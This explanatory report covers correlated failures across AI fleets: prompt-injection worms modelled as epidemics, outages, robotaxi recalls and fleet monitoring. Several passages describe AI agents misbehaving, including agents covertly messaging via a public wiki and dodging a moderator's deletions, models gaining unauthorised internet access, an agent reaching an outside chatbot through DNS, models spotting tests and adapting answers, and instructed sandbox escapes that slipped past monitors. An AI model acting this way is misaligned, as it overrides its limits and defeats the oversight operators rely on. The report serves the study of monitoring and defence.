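Attacks don't always need a uniform population to spread. The same Chinese feature reports that the AgentWorm study attacked agents built on five different models and succeeded 63% of the time. Plain-language instructions can work on any model that reads and follows them, whereas a traditional computer worm usually needs a specific flaw in a particular program.

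### When an outbreak dies out

A simple formula from the study of epidemics shows how much uniformity matters. Let k be the number of other agents that an infected agent reaches, s the share of agents running a susceptible model, and t the chance that the injection succeeds on a susceptible agent it reaches. The average number of new infections from each infected agent is then

R = k × s × t

As with computer worms, an outbreak tends to grow if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements.

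| Case | k | s | t | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent runs the susceptible model | 5 | 100% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Half of them do | 5 | 50% | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 40% of them do | 5 | 40% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Everyone runs it, but after a patch | 5 | 100% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Everyone runs it, but each agent reaches only one other | 1 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With k at 5 and t at 0.5, the outbreak dies out when fewer than 40% of agents run the susceptible model. A patch that cuts t to 0.1 brings R down to 0.5 even if every agent runs that model. So a developer who can patch the whole fleet in time reduces the spread more than an even market split between two models would. At an R of 2.5, one infected agent leads to almost 10,000 new infections in the tenth round. If each round takes ten minutes, the tenth round ends less than two hours after the start.

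Diversity is useful partly because it is already in place when an attack begins. Even when it doesn't bring R below 1, it raises the chance that an outbreak will die out early by luck. In a large population, an outbreak that starts with one agent dies out by itself about 4% of the time if every agent is susceptible, and about 55% of the time if half are. An attacker can start again, so this only delays a larger outbreak.

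The formula counts every model outside the share s as immune, and the AgentWorm result suggests this is too optimistic. Suppose 40% of agents run a model on which the injection works half the time, and the other 60% run models on which it works a fifth of the time. R is then 5 × (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 1.6, so the outbreak grows even though the share running the most vulnerable model is only at the threshold. Adding a second supplier helps only as far as its models resist the same injection.

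Agents also don't meet at random. A company that uses one assistant for all its staff may be uniform even if the wider market is mixed. Its agents mostly exchange messages with one another, so s is close to 100% for them.

Operators can lower k without changing the model. Cross suggests requiring human approval before an agent sends messages in bulk or overwrites shared files, which would limit how many others an infected agent reaches. Checking an agent's output before another agent reads it would lower t, as the warning prompt does. Papadopoulos and colleagues give an equivalent threshold. If the chance of infection at each meeting is p, a mind virus tends to spread when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. A warning that cut p from 50% to 1% would raise that threshold from 2 to 100.

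### Messages on a public wiki

Copies of a model can also influence one another without any attacker. On September 4, 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, an investigation of AI agents that had used public wikis to exchange messages. The agents had turned a German website into a bulletin board (Reuters, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the next day that the agents were its own and said that such incidents called for more transparency (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

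The agents seem to have been doing timed research tasks on the web. They had permission to read websites, but they also found sites where they could write, and left answers there for other agents working on similar tasks. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives the investigators' timeline. On May 24, agents began posting lists of links on DSEWiki, a dormant site for German software developers. A human moderator noticed the pages on June 2 and began cleaning them up as spam. From June 16, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week.

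By June 19, agents had noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ", which would be among the last deleted, and one agent left a notice telling others where to look. Once one agent had posted this trick, any agent that read the page could use it.

A public page can make k in the formula very large, because a single message reaches every agent that visits. A page that many agents read and trust would therefore be a good place to plant an injection. The agents on the wiki were sharing answers, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that an outsider had planted one there. In Vaid's experiments, agents cheated far more often after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, which suggests that shared notes can spread bad habits even when nobody intends it.

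Willison wondered how so many agents had found the same obscure wiki. Training may have taught them to use it. If agents that used the wiki scored better, training would have strengthened whatever led them there, and later copies would have started with the habit in their weights. Alternatively, similar agents facing the same problem may have simply arrived at the same solution. The way the investigators found the messages gives this second explanation some support. They asked Kimi K3, a model from a different company, where agents might be able to leave messages, and this type of wiki software was second on its list of wikis. Models trained on much of the same text may be able to find a common meeting place without arranging it.

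Other sites besides the original wiki were involved, and volunteers began to find them within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the agents had tried many approaches on a variety of sites, and that some of this activity took place before or after the period covered by the first report.

The moderator had to remove the pages one at a time while thousands of agents could add more. The edits stopped on June 22, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down, but another burst on a different topic followed on July 1 and 2. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports that the coordination went undetected until late August. The messages stayed online through the summer, so any agent that came across them after the edits stopped could still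 have read them.

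## Outages of the shared service, from chatbots to driverless cars

A request to a hosted model typically passes through a network, a login check and a system that limits each customer's use before it reaches a server that runs the model. If any of these stops working, many copies fail together, even though nothing is wrong with the model. Driverless taxis similarly depend on shared software and remote staff, and their failures are easier to see because the cars stop in the street.

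### Three outages with sound weights

On January 14, 2026, Anthropic released a change to its serving system that accidentally reduced the number of requests its servers could handle. According to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5* (2026), users got errors from both models in the chat product, the API and Claude Code. Engineers rolled the change back and restored full capacity. Anthropic says the incident lasted about four hours, though almost five passed between its first public notice and its announcement that a fix was in place. An earlier fix was apparently not enough. Opus and Sonnet have different weights, but a product that used one as a backup for the other would have had errors from both.

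OpenAI had a longer outage in June 2025. A daily update to the operating system on its GPU servers restarted a program that manages network connections. This program conflicted with another one, and the affected servers lost the routes that tell them where to send data. OpenAI reports that errors peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT users and 25% for API users. If the ChatGPT errors struck at random, a user who tried three times at the peak would have about a 4% chance of failing every time. Retrying would therefore help an individual user, but when servers are short of capacity, the added load can prolong the outage if everyone does it.

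The engineers had no emergency tool for quickly reconnecting the servers, so they had to reinstall the servers' systems. They began at 2:00 a.m., added an automated restart at 6:49, and finished at 3:00 p.m., more than 15 hours after the outage began. CrowdStrike's customers had faced a similar problem in 2024, when their broken computers could not receive the fix. OpenAI could rebuild its servers centrally, so most of its recovery took much less time than theirs.

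A shared service can fail because of a part that does not run a model. On June 2, 2026, a new configuration made one of OpenAI's internal services connect repeatedly to a system that several products relied on. Some ChatGPT users could not log in, and some API customers waited longer for answers to begin. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, rejected requests with an error code that normally means a customer has sent too many, so some customers may have looked for the fault in their own software. OpenAI had a temporary fix for Codex after about 50 minutes and restored the other services after about two and a quarter hours (OpenAI, 2026).

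Each of these outages began with a routine change by the provider. After the first, OpenAI switched off automatic daily updates on its GPU servers. After the second, it promised to make better use of canary deployments, a form of gradual rollout.

### Two suppliers, one cloud

A second supplier protects a customer from such outages only if the two suppliers don't depend on the same thing. If each supplier is down 0.5% of the time and their outages are independent, both are down together for about 13 minutes a year. If a fifth of each supplier's downtime instead comes from a cloud region that both use, they are down together for about nine hours a year, even though each supplier's total downtime is the same.

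Good figures on how many businesses depend on the same few providers are hard to find. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of 30 widely used AI agents relied on three families of models, but they didn't count the agents' customers. Reinsurance News quotes a warning from the Swiss Re Institute, the research arm of a large reinsurer, that growing reliance on a few cloud and AI providers increases systemic risk. It adds that data on actual losses remain very limited. Separate research by the institute and the London School of Economics found that Fortune 100 companies now report 24% more causal links between their risks than in 2019, partly because of AI. Some of that increase may come from companies describing their risks more carefully.

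On November 23, 2026, the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen released a joint report, *The AI resilience challenge*. In its announcement, *AI Resilience* (2026), the university warned that failures could spread across industries because seemingly independent AI systems share weaknesses. The researchers distinguish concentration, where many organisations depend on one provider, model or piece of infrastructure, from correlation, where separate systems make similar errors without any common outage. A company can reduce one without the other, since two models on separate clouds may still misread the same contract, and two very different models may go offline together if they use the same data centre.

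Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, describes how the researchers sort risks by how well people understand them and how far losses could spread. The risks range from limited losses that existing insurance can in principle cover to systemic losses whose causes and size nobody can determine in advance. An outage like OpenAI's in 2025 falls in between, because it has an identifiable cause but affects many companies at once. A shared tendency among AI systems to make subtle mistakes is harder to insure, since it may be unclear what went wrong or who is liable.

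The report is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. As Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out, the report identifies possible exposures but does not measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost. It is therefore better evidence of an insurer's concerns than of the size of the risk.

Zurich's advice doesn't depend on that size. The company recommends that organisations trace their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers and test whether they can keep essential work going or switch to an alternative. This could reveal that a backup runs on the same cloud as the main system. Zurich also suggests watching the insurance market for signs that risks are becoming unmanageable, such as higher premiums and more exclusions. The signs so far are mixed. US regulators have approved most requests to exclude AI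 damage from corporate policies, but Cueto cites a Reuters report from August that several insurers were mostly clarifying how their cyber policies apply to AI and adding few exclusions.

### One crash and 950 cars

A robotaxi company runs essentially the same driving system in every car of a given generation. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

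Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible because it clears the road, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car. Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, that its cars could wrongly pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path. NHTSA had already been investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians.

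Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 vehicles and estimates that 100% of them had the defect. In a recall for a badly made part, often only some of the cars have a faulty one. Every Cruise car with the affected software had the same rule for what to do after a collision, so a single crash showed how the rest might behave. The fix also applied to all of them. According to Krisher (2023), in *GM's Cruise self-driving unit is recalling all its cars to update software*, cars with the new software would stay where they were in similar cases.

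California withdrew Cruise's permits for driverless cars before the recall. Cruise then voluntarily stopped driverless operation nationwide, according to TFLcar's *Cruise Launches Recall for 950 Robotaxis After Pedestrian Accident*. Because the cars run identical software, one car's behaviour is much stronger evidence about the others than one human driver's is about other drivers, and so a stronger reason to halt them all. No regulator would take every human driver off the road because one had dragged a pedestrian, since other drivers might have stopped.

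### When stopping becomes the hazard

Making cars stay still was the right repair for the Cruise fault, but it can also cause trouble. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, explains that these cars generally stop when they cannot determine what to do. If one car stops, others can usually drive around it. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put many Waymo cars in that situation at the same time.

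The power cut affected nearly a third of the city and turned off traffic lights across major roads. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm its choice before it crosses. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers in streets already congested.

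A small rise in requests can cause long delays once it exceeds what the staff can handle. Suppose ten people answer requests and each request takes 30 seconds, so that together they can answer 20 a minute. If five requests a minute arrive, hardly any car has to wait. If 25 a minute arrive, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. (These numbers are invented, since Waymo's account includes neither the size of its staff nor the number of cars that stalled.)

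Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. The checks can make each crossing safer, but their effect on traffic depends on how many cars request them at once, so testing one car at one junction with its traffic lights out would not reveal the problem.

The effect on traffic can also grow faster than the number of stopped cars. Suppose a street has two lanes in one direction, and each lane independently has a 1% chance of being blocked by a stopped car on any given block. Both lanes are then blocked on 0.01% of blocks. If the chance rises to 30%, both are blocked on 9% of blocks, so a 30-fold increase in stopped cars makes complete blockages 900 times as common.

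A commentator for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the cars and their remote staff treat each vehicle as a separate case.

Mission Local (2025) reported that Waymo suspended its San Francisco service a little after 7 p.m. and had cars back on the roads by Sunday afternoon. The company told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought cars back to their depots in waves. Police officers had to direct traffic at some junctions, and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay home. Waymo then began updating the whole fleet with information about regional power cuts, so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. All the cars shared the rule that had helped cause the jam, so Waymo could change it across the fleet.

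A larger simultaneous stop followed in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026, when more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze, some of them on overpasses and elevated roads. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., Caixin Global (2026) reports. Nobody was hurt, but some passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic, GDN Online reports. Stopping may strand passengers on an elevated road even if it would protect them on a quiet street.

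Police blamed a "system failure", and the cause was still under investigation the next day. The fault could have been in the cars' software, the network or a central server, so the incident is clear evidence that the cars shared a dependency, but it doesn't show which one failed.

According to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026), the Chinese government suspended new licences for level-four vehicles, which need no human driver under set conditions, and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews. The suspension also stopped Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide from expanding. Running different software from Baidu's would not have protected a company, because the regulator treated the failure as a reason to look at the whole industry.

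On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, describes cars blocking the road for hours. The incident is weaker evidence of a problem with uniform software, because the jam also held up human drivers. But electric cars that idle in the same jam may run out of charge at about the same time, and each dead car makes the jam worse for the others.

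### Recalls that reach every car

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why some of its cars had driven past school buses that were letting children on or off. The driving system had long included a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. A car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

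Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident happened on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. Between November 5 and 17 the company updated all 3,067 affected cars in stages. There were no collisions, but Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault.

NHTSA had opened an investigation in October after a media report. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on December 2, when every car already had the new software. Waymo owned all the cars, so it did not need to notify owners or ask anyone to visit a garage. The recall put the fault and the repair on the public record.

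The repair may have been incomplete. Austin's school district counted 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Five came after Waymo's November 5 letter reassuring the district about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The staged rollout might explain some of these, because not every car had the update yet, but school officials pointed to at least three incidents after the rollout had finished (The Washington Times, 2025). It is easy to verify that every car has an update, but this doesn't prove that the update works in every situation.

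Waymo could also change where its cars drove, which was much faster than changing how they drove. The table compares the school-bus fault with two others from 2026.

| Fault | Cars recalled | Incident | Limits on where cars drove | New software in every car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | September 22, 2025 | None listed in the recall filing | 56 days after the incident |
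| Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | April 20, 2026 | Same day | Still in development on May 6 |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 3,871 | May 18, 2026 | Next day | 42 days after the incident |

The flooding incident involved one empty car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its maps and weather controls that day to keep the whole fleet away from places and conditions where fast roads were likely to flood. The incident led to a recall of software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have been present for four years beforehand.

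Such limits also prevent journeys that the cars would have completed safely. They are most useful when the company can predict where the fault will matter. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving at the times children usually travelled to and from school. Doing so would probably have prevented many of the later incidents, but it would have reduced service during busy hours.

On freeways, it was harder to predict where a fault would appear. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past signs closing ramps in Phoenix and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to such closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the system may have put too much weight on avoiding other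 hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone.

Seven cars made the same mistake in one region on one day, which is a correlated failure. The earlier measures applied to the fleet but had not prevented it. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on June 16, and started returning to freeways on June 25. That software will keep facing new conditions. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the company is expanding across 15 US cities, where its cars keep encountering situations for which they have no set response.

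## Watching the whole fleet at once

Waymo's engineers found the school-bus fault while investigating a rise in such incidents. A passenger might have seen one car make the mistake, but only someone with records from the whole fleet could see that it was becoming more common. The developer of a hosted AI model has the same advantage over its customers.

### Too rare for one customer to notice

Suppose a fault affects one request in a million, and the developer handles a billion requests a day. The fault then occurs about 1,000 times a day. A customer who sends 10,000 requests a day would see it once every 100 days on average, and has a 37% chance of not seeing it at all in that time.

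If an update doubles the rate, the developer's daily count goes from about 1,000 to about 2,000. A count of 1,000 typically varies by about 32 (its square root) by chance, so the jump would stand out within hours. The customer would see one case every 50 days instead of one every 100, and would probably need more than a year to be confident that anything had changed.

With only one case to look at, the customer may also dismiss it as bad luck, whereas the developer can compare 1,000 cases and look for a common factor, such as a particular tool, language or type of server.

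### From occurrence to recognition

The fault can occur this often and still go unrecognised, because the 1,000 cases are scattered among a billion requests and many faulty answers look like ordinary ones. Even if the developer's staff could read a random sample of a million requests every day, the sample would contain about one case, which the reader might well miss.

Developers therefore use classifiers to search much more of the traffic. Suppose a classifier flags 99% of real cases and one in every 1,000 harmless requests. Each day it will flag 990 real cases and about a million harmless requests, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. A slower, more expensive model can then review the alarms. If it dismisses 99% of the false ones and keeps 90% of the real ones, about 10,000 false alarms and 890 real cases remain. One in 12 of the remaining alarms is then real, a ratio human reviewers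 can work with.

Anthropic ran a search of this kind on its training and test records in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July after using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. That search had missed some tests with internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth incident from January.

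Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. All four came from tests that one outside partner had built, so the tiny average rate across all the transcripts is misleading.

The January incident had been in Anthropic's records for about seven months before anyone recognised it. But because the company had kept those records, it could go back and search them for something nobody had been looking for in January.

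Recognition can be much faster when a monitor is already set up to detect the problem. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) describes an OpenAI case in which an agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

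### Looking for faults nobody has thought of

A classifier mostly finds the kinds of fault its builders had in mind. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to find patterns nobody had predicted, without staff reading private conversations.

A model first reads each conversation and notes a few attributes, such as its topic and language, leaving out personal details. Clio converts one of each conversation's notes into a list of numbers, so that similar notes get similar numbers, and uses these lists to group the conversations. A model then writes a title and a summary for each group. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another check removes any summary that still contains private information. Analysts browse the remaining summaries.

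Clio put 94% of 19,476 invented conversations with known topics in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. In real use, Clio uncovered a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to produce search-engine spam, a kind of coordinated misuse that can be invisible in any single conversation. Anthropic also used Clio to find subjects on which its safety classifiers raised too many alarms or too few.

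Clio's privacy rules make it less useful for finding rare faults. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on how to extract private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. With that minimum, a fault that occurs in one conversation in a million would need a sample of about 50 million conversations to form its own group. At the 2024 rate, each search would cost about $24,000.

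Even then, the cases would end up in the same group only if the model's notes mentioned the fault. If Clio sorts conversations by topic, a wrong answer about tax and a wrong answer about cooking go into different groups. Clio is probably much better at revealing what people use a model for, including organised misuse, than at revealing scattered mistakes. Lowering the minimum would help with rare faults, but would also make it easier to extract private information, which is the problem *CLIOPATRA* examines.

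User reports can reveal faults that no classifier was built to catch. A programmer will notice that their code no longer runs, but can't tell whether the cause is in the weights, the servers or the harness. Most people who get a bad answer never report it. If one in 200 does, the 1,000 daily cases produce five reports a day, mixed in with unrelated complaints.

Developers can also learn from each other's threat reports, which describe attempts at misuse. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said the company had seen and blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons and referred readers to its latest threat report. A rival developer can search its own logs for the methods in such a report. It still has to build its own fix, but it doesn't have to discover the attack itself.

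### A month of misrouted requests

Anthropic was slow to find the three serving faults that degraded Claude in the summer of 2025, even though it had central records. On August 5, its routing software began sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer inputs. Two more bugs appeared on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code. The other sometimes removed the most likely next token from the options the model could choose from.

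On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers, which sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 16% on August 31. By then, developers were posting examples of bad answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, and some people suspected the company of secretly limiting its models. Anthropic rolled back the setting that corrupted text on September 2 and fixed the routing on September 4, 30 days after the misrouting began.

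A fault like this is easy to miss in an average for the whole fleet. Suppose each misrouted answer scores ten points lower on a 100-point quality scale. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the fleet's average falls by 0.08 points, and if 16% are, it falls by 1.6. If the average normally moves by half a point from day to day, nobody would notice the smaller drop. But if the developer calculated a separate average for each type of server, the average for the affected servers would fall by the full ten points from the beginning.

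Splitting the data also produces more false alarms. If a developer watches 1,000 separate groups and sets each group's alarm to go off by chance once in 100 days, it will get about ten false alarms a day.

Anthropic's postmortem gives several reasons for the delay. The company's evaluations were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes, so when complaints jumped on August 29, engineers did not immediately suspect the routine change made that day. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

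The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too. So some people got a run of poor answers while others using the same model had no trouble. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

The bug that dropped likely tokens was the hardest to diagnose. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem. They removed it on August 26 because they thought they had fixed the cause, but the removal exposed a deeper error in the compiler for Google's chips. The error appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, so a prompt could fail once and work on the next attempt.

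Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the live service. InfoQ quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of software, and thought Anthropic was relying too much on evaluations of the finished model. Both kinds of test would be useful, because a unit test can catch a broken calculation before release but won't reveal that working software is sending requests to the wrong place.

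### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

The problems with Claude Code in the spring of 2026 came from the product around the model, so better evaluations of the serving layer did not prevent them.

| Change | Period in use | Models affected | How Anthropic found the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users complained |
| Old reasoning cleared at every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Engineers investigated users' reports |
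| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Engineers tested the prompt with lines removed |

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble telling the complaints apart from ordinary variation in user feedback. The changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. They also overlapped, since the memory bug had already been active for 12 days when Anthropic restored the old level of reasoning on April 7, so some users would have seen little improvement.

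Anthropic chose the lower reasoning level deliberately, because users had complained that the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting made the model slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users cared more about the lost ability than Anthropic had expected, though the tests were not obviously wrong. More error monitoring would not have settled whether the added speed was worth the lost ability.

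The memory bug was an ordinary programming mistake, and it got past human reviewers, automated reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic's staff use Claude Code themselves, but two unrelated experiments made the bug harder for them to reproduce. One ran only on the company's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week, partly because only idle sessions triggered the bug.

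Anthropic later used its automated review tool to check the faulty code again. The tool found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 with access to all the relevant code, but not when it ran on Opus 4.6. The company also promised that more of its staff would use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. Staff had been testing the same weights that customers used, but not always the same harness.

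In both years, Anthropic credited users with helping it find the faults, especially users who sent examples that engineers could reproduce. In 2025, users also noticed that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, before the company rolled it back. Many of these faults made answers worse without making them clearly wrong, and people who used a model for the same work every day were well placed to notice.

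### Conversations the developer cannot read

Relaxing Anthropic's privacy rules would have helped its engineers reproduce the 2025 faults, but it would also have given them access to many conversations the faults had not affected.

Developers can see even less of what some customers do. The published Clio results exclude all business customers, including all API users, and customers with zero-retention agreements, whose conversations the developer does not store. A classifier can still check these customers' requests as they pass through, if the agreement allows it. But without stored conversations, nobody can go back later and search for a fault the classifier was not looking for, which is how Anthropic found the January incident.

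When another company's cloud runs the model, the conversations may stay in that company's records. Anthropic could still report what share of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers on Amazon's and Google's services in 2025. Counting misrouted requests doesn't require reading them, but finding out why a customer's contract summaries have got worse usually does. Developers normally receive no records from open-weight copies on other people's computers.

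Being unable to read part of the traffic hardly matters for a fault that occurs at random. If the developer can read only 40% of a billion daily requests, it still has about 400 cases of the one-in-a-million fault. But it could miss a fault concentrated in the other 60%. Suppose a model misreads a certain kind of clause in long loan agreements, and nearly everyone who uses it on such documents is a bank with a zero-retention agreement. The developer could then have hundreds of millions of readable requests a day without an example of the fault. Each bank would have a few examples, and the developer would depend on the banks to report them.

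### Testing one copy to learn about all of them

Before a developer releases a model, it has no record of real use, but it can test one copy. Because the copies share their weights, asking one copy 10,000 questions tests those weights as well as asking 10,000 copies one question each.

If a model passes N independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 3/N, because a rate that high would have produced at least one failure with a probability of about 95%. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could therefore still have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which would produce 300,000 failures a day at a billion requests a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

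Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learned more from a small test by estimating the probability that each question would draw a harmful answer, even if the model had answered it safely. In many cases they could calculate this from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for a rare answer to appear.

They then looked at how p, the probability of a harmful answer to the most dangerous question, grew as they added questions. Their method assumes that −log(−log p) rises by about the same amount each time the number of questions grows tenfold. For example, suppose p is 1 in 10^4 for the worst of 100 questions and 1 in 10^3 for the worst of 1,000. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the method predicts that it will fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, to 2.25 for 10,000 questions and about 1.69 for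 100,000. The worst of 100,000 questions would then draw a harmful answer about 2% of the time, although the small test might not have produced any.

When the researchers used 900 questions to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is precise enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to estimate a failure rate reliably. Each forecast depends on only the ten highest scores in the test. The method also assumes that the test questions come from the same mixture as real ones, so it cannot predict a failure on a type of request the test leaves out.

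The rule of three depends on the same assumption. It also requires the tested copy to have the same harness, system prompt and serving software as the released copies, and the model to behave in the test as it would in use.

### Models that notice the test

OpenAI says newer models can often tell when they are being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) explains that inconsistencies in a test's data or in the replies from its simulated tools can reveal the test. A model that notices may give the answer the testers want to see.

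The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can suspect this without acting on it. But if a model with the same rate always behaved well when it suspected a test, only 4% of its tests would show how it behaved otherwise. Of 10,000 tests without a failure, only 400 would count, and by the rule of three, the failure rate when the model suspected nothing could be as high as 1 in 133.

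Monitoring real use partly gets around this problem, because real requests are not tests. It depends on monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. One important kind of evidence is the reasoning that models write down as they work. In May 2026, the institute warned that such evidence could become less useful. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

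The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only problems that would take about six. If a model can do more of its work without writing anything, its written reasoning will give a monitor less information.

UK AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. A monitor checked the models' actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.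 UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards switched off. Because the model was told to escape, the result is evidence of what it can do when instructed and doesn't show how often it would try on its own.

A developer often runs the same monitor over much of its fleet, so if one copy finds a way past the monitor, other copies in the same situation likely will too. The developer would then have a correlated failure missing from its counts. Rein argues that developers should treat the systems that record and display agents' actions as critical to security, since a log is only useful if the agent can't tamper with it. So far, agents have been relatively bad at hiding what they did.

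### How much weight the monitoring can bear

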